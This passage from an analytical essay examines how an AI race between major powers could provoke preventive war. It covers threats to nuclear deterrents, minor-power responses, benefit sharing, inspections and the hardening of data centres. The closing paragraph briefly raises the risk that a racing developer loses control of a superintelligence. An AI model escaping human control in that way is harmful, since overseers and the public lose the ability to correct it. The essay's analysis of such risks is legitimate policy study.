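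Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that governments would go to war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Even if they don't, it is hard to picture one nuclear power attacking another over "ostensibly harmless activity". Rendall and colleagues add that this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Mazarr expects progress to be too gradual and uneven for such a moment. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see a long competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He concedes that leaders could act on a mistaken belief.

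A war over Taiwan and its chip factories could also lead rivals to use force against an AI leader. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Delaney notes that once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan, attacks on AI projects would seem much less extreme.

### If AI threatened nuclear deterrents

Monteiro expects major powers to comply with a superpower that defends the status quo, since their nuclear weapons already assure their survival. AI could weaken that assurance if it helped the leader find and destroy submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defence that intercepted every missile. A major power that lost its deterrent would become a minor power by Monteiro's definition. With no protector either, it would be in extreme self-help.

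Monteiro excluded the end point of this process from his theory. If a superpower could disarm every other state in a first strike, no major powers would be left. His account of fear still applies before that point. A state that expected to lose its deterrent would have the same motive to arm as Iraq or North Korea, but it would still have usable nuclear weapons. In the last row of the table, fear for the government's survival more than doubles the risk of war that the rival will accept.

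Experts disagree about whether AI could enable a state to disarm a nuclear rival. One of the main questions in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, is whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mostly put destructive capabilities in more hands. According to Rendall and colleagues, one contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, argues that countermeasures would defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear state and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Delaney thinks an attempt might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. A leader considering a first strike would need to be nearly certain of success against weapons it had never been able to test itself against, so large arsenals will probably deter for longer than the most dramatic forecasts imply. Small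 arsenals are more exposed, and North Korea, with about 50 warheads, would have reason to worry long before Russia did.

A threatened state could respond without attacking the AI leader's data centres, by building more warheads, hiding them better or letting computers decide when to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, the "dead hand", for fear that a first strike would kill its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think automation could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. These responses seem more likely than a preventive attack, because a government can take these steps on its own territory. They would still raise the risk of war by accident or misjudgment, even if the AI leader never planned a first strike.

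### What minor powers could do

A minor power has much less to gain from attacking a leading AI project because it could rarely cause more than a short delay. The leader could also retaliate without risking nuclear war. In the worked example, such an attack makes sense only if the attacker is almost sure to escape blame. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make attacks harder to trace, which would especially help weak states. But a leader that couldn't identify the attacker might punish the wrong government.

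Minor powers could resist in other ways. Some supply chipmaking machines, minerals or data centre sites that the leader needs. Most of these suppliers are American partners that have more to gain by bargaining, as the Gulf states did when they traded closer alignment for chips. A hostile state could use freely downloadable models to improve its defences and its means of hurting a stronger enemy. Some of the Perry World House and RAND papers consider the possibility that AI will put destructive capabilities in more hands. If it does, such a state might find it easier to inflict heavy losses on an invader. A leader that builds data centres abroad to win allies also puts some of those centres closer to its enemies.

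A state that the United States cuts off can also turn to China for chips and models, at least while China has any to spare. Minor powers would lose this alternative if one country pulled far ahead in AI. But having another supplier does not guarantee military protection. Russia had ties with Serbia in 1999 and with Iran in 2026, and fought for neither.

The greater danger for these states may be that AI lets the leader fight them with fewer losses. In the first worked example, low losses from fighting were enough to turn peace into war. If AI reduced the leader's casualties and helped it find hidden weapons, a state such as Iran would have a stronger reason to want a nuclear deterrent and less chance of building one in secret. Most minor powers would probably still comply, but the few that did not could face the wars Monteiro describes more often, even if no rival ever attacked the leader's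 AI projects.

### Shared benefits and verified limits

The leader could try to remove its rival's motive to attack by promising it a share of the gains. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that even competing powers can find arrangements that benefit all of them, and that uncertainty about who will win makes such arrangements more attractive. AI might also increase the total to be shared. In the worked example, if the stake grew eightfold, the rival's 0.05 would become 0.4, leaving it no worse off than before. That reasoning applies to income but not to military security, where one side's advantage is the other's weakness.

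The rival also has to believe that the leader will keep a promise to share after it succeeds. If the leader promised the rival its present 0.4 a year and the rival fully believed it, stopping the project would be worth nothing to the rival. If the rival thought the leader had an even chance of keeping its word, it would expect 0.225 a year, and stopping the project would still be worth 1.58. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro find that power makes assurances less believable, which is a particular problem here because the leader would have to keep its promise when it is at its strongest.

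Delaney suggests that a leader able to defeat any opponent might still leave its rivals alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from rapid economic growth and could put its cities at risk if some enemy warheads survived. He also suggests that the United States could instruct its AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block attempts to build a replacement without that rule. But he doubts Washington would accept such a restriction, and other governments would need a way to check that it had.

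Verified limits are more promising because they apply before the leader has enough power to ignore its promises. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and ways to confirm where chips are. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, making AI projects visible in this way could remove the need to act on suspicion.

However, inspections show a rival where the important sites are, and Iran has cited attacks on its declared sites as a reason to keep inspectors out. Limits on computing power may also stop working in the long run, when Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement based on counting chips could therefore work for a time, but perhaps not for long.

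Researchers also disagree about whether to protect data centres from attack. Mazarr recommends dispersing and hardening them, along with formal pledges by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or restricting it. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see heavy hardening as a drastic escalation.

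In the worked example, hardening that cut the attack's chance of success from 50 to 10 percent would lower the highest acceptable risk of war from 7.9 to 1.6 percent. But hardening would take time, and a rival that saw it begin might strike before it was finished. Dispersed sites are also harder to inspect. Hardening is therefore safest if it comes early, while rivals still doubt that the project threatens them, and if the leader accepts some inspection in return.

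Rendall and colleagues argue that the leader has its own reasons to share safety research. They worry that a race would leave too little time for this research, so that whoever won might lose control of its AI. No government wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each gains if the others know how to prevent it. The United States followed similar reasoning in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that block the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would weaken one motive for sabotage, the fear of an AI that nobody controls, but it would do little to reassure a government that fears an AI under its rival's full control.
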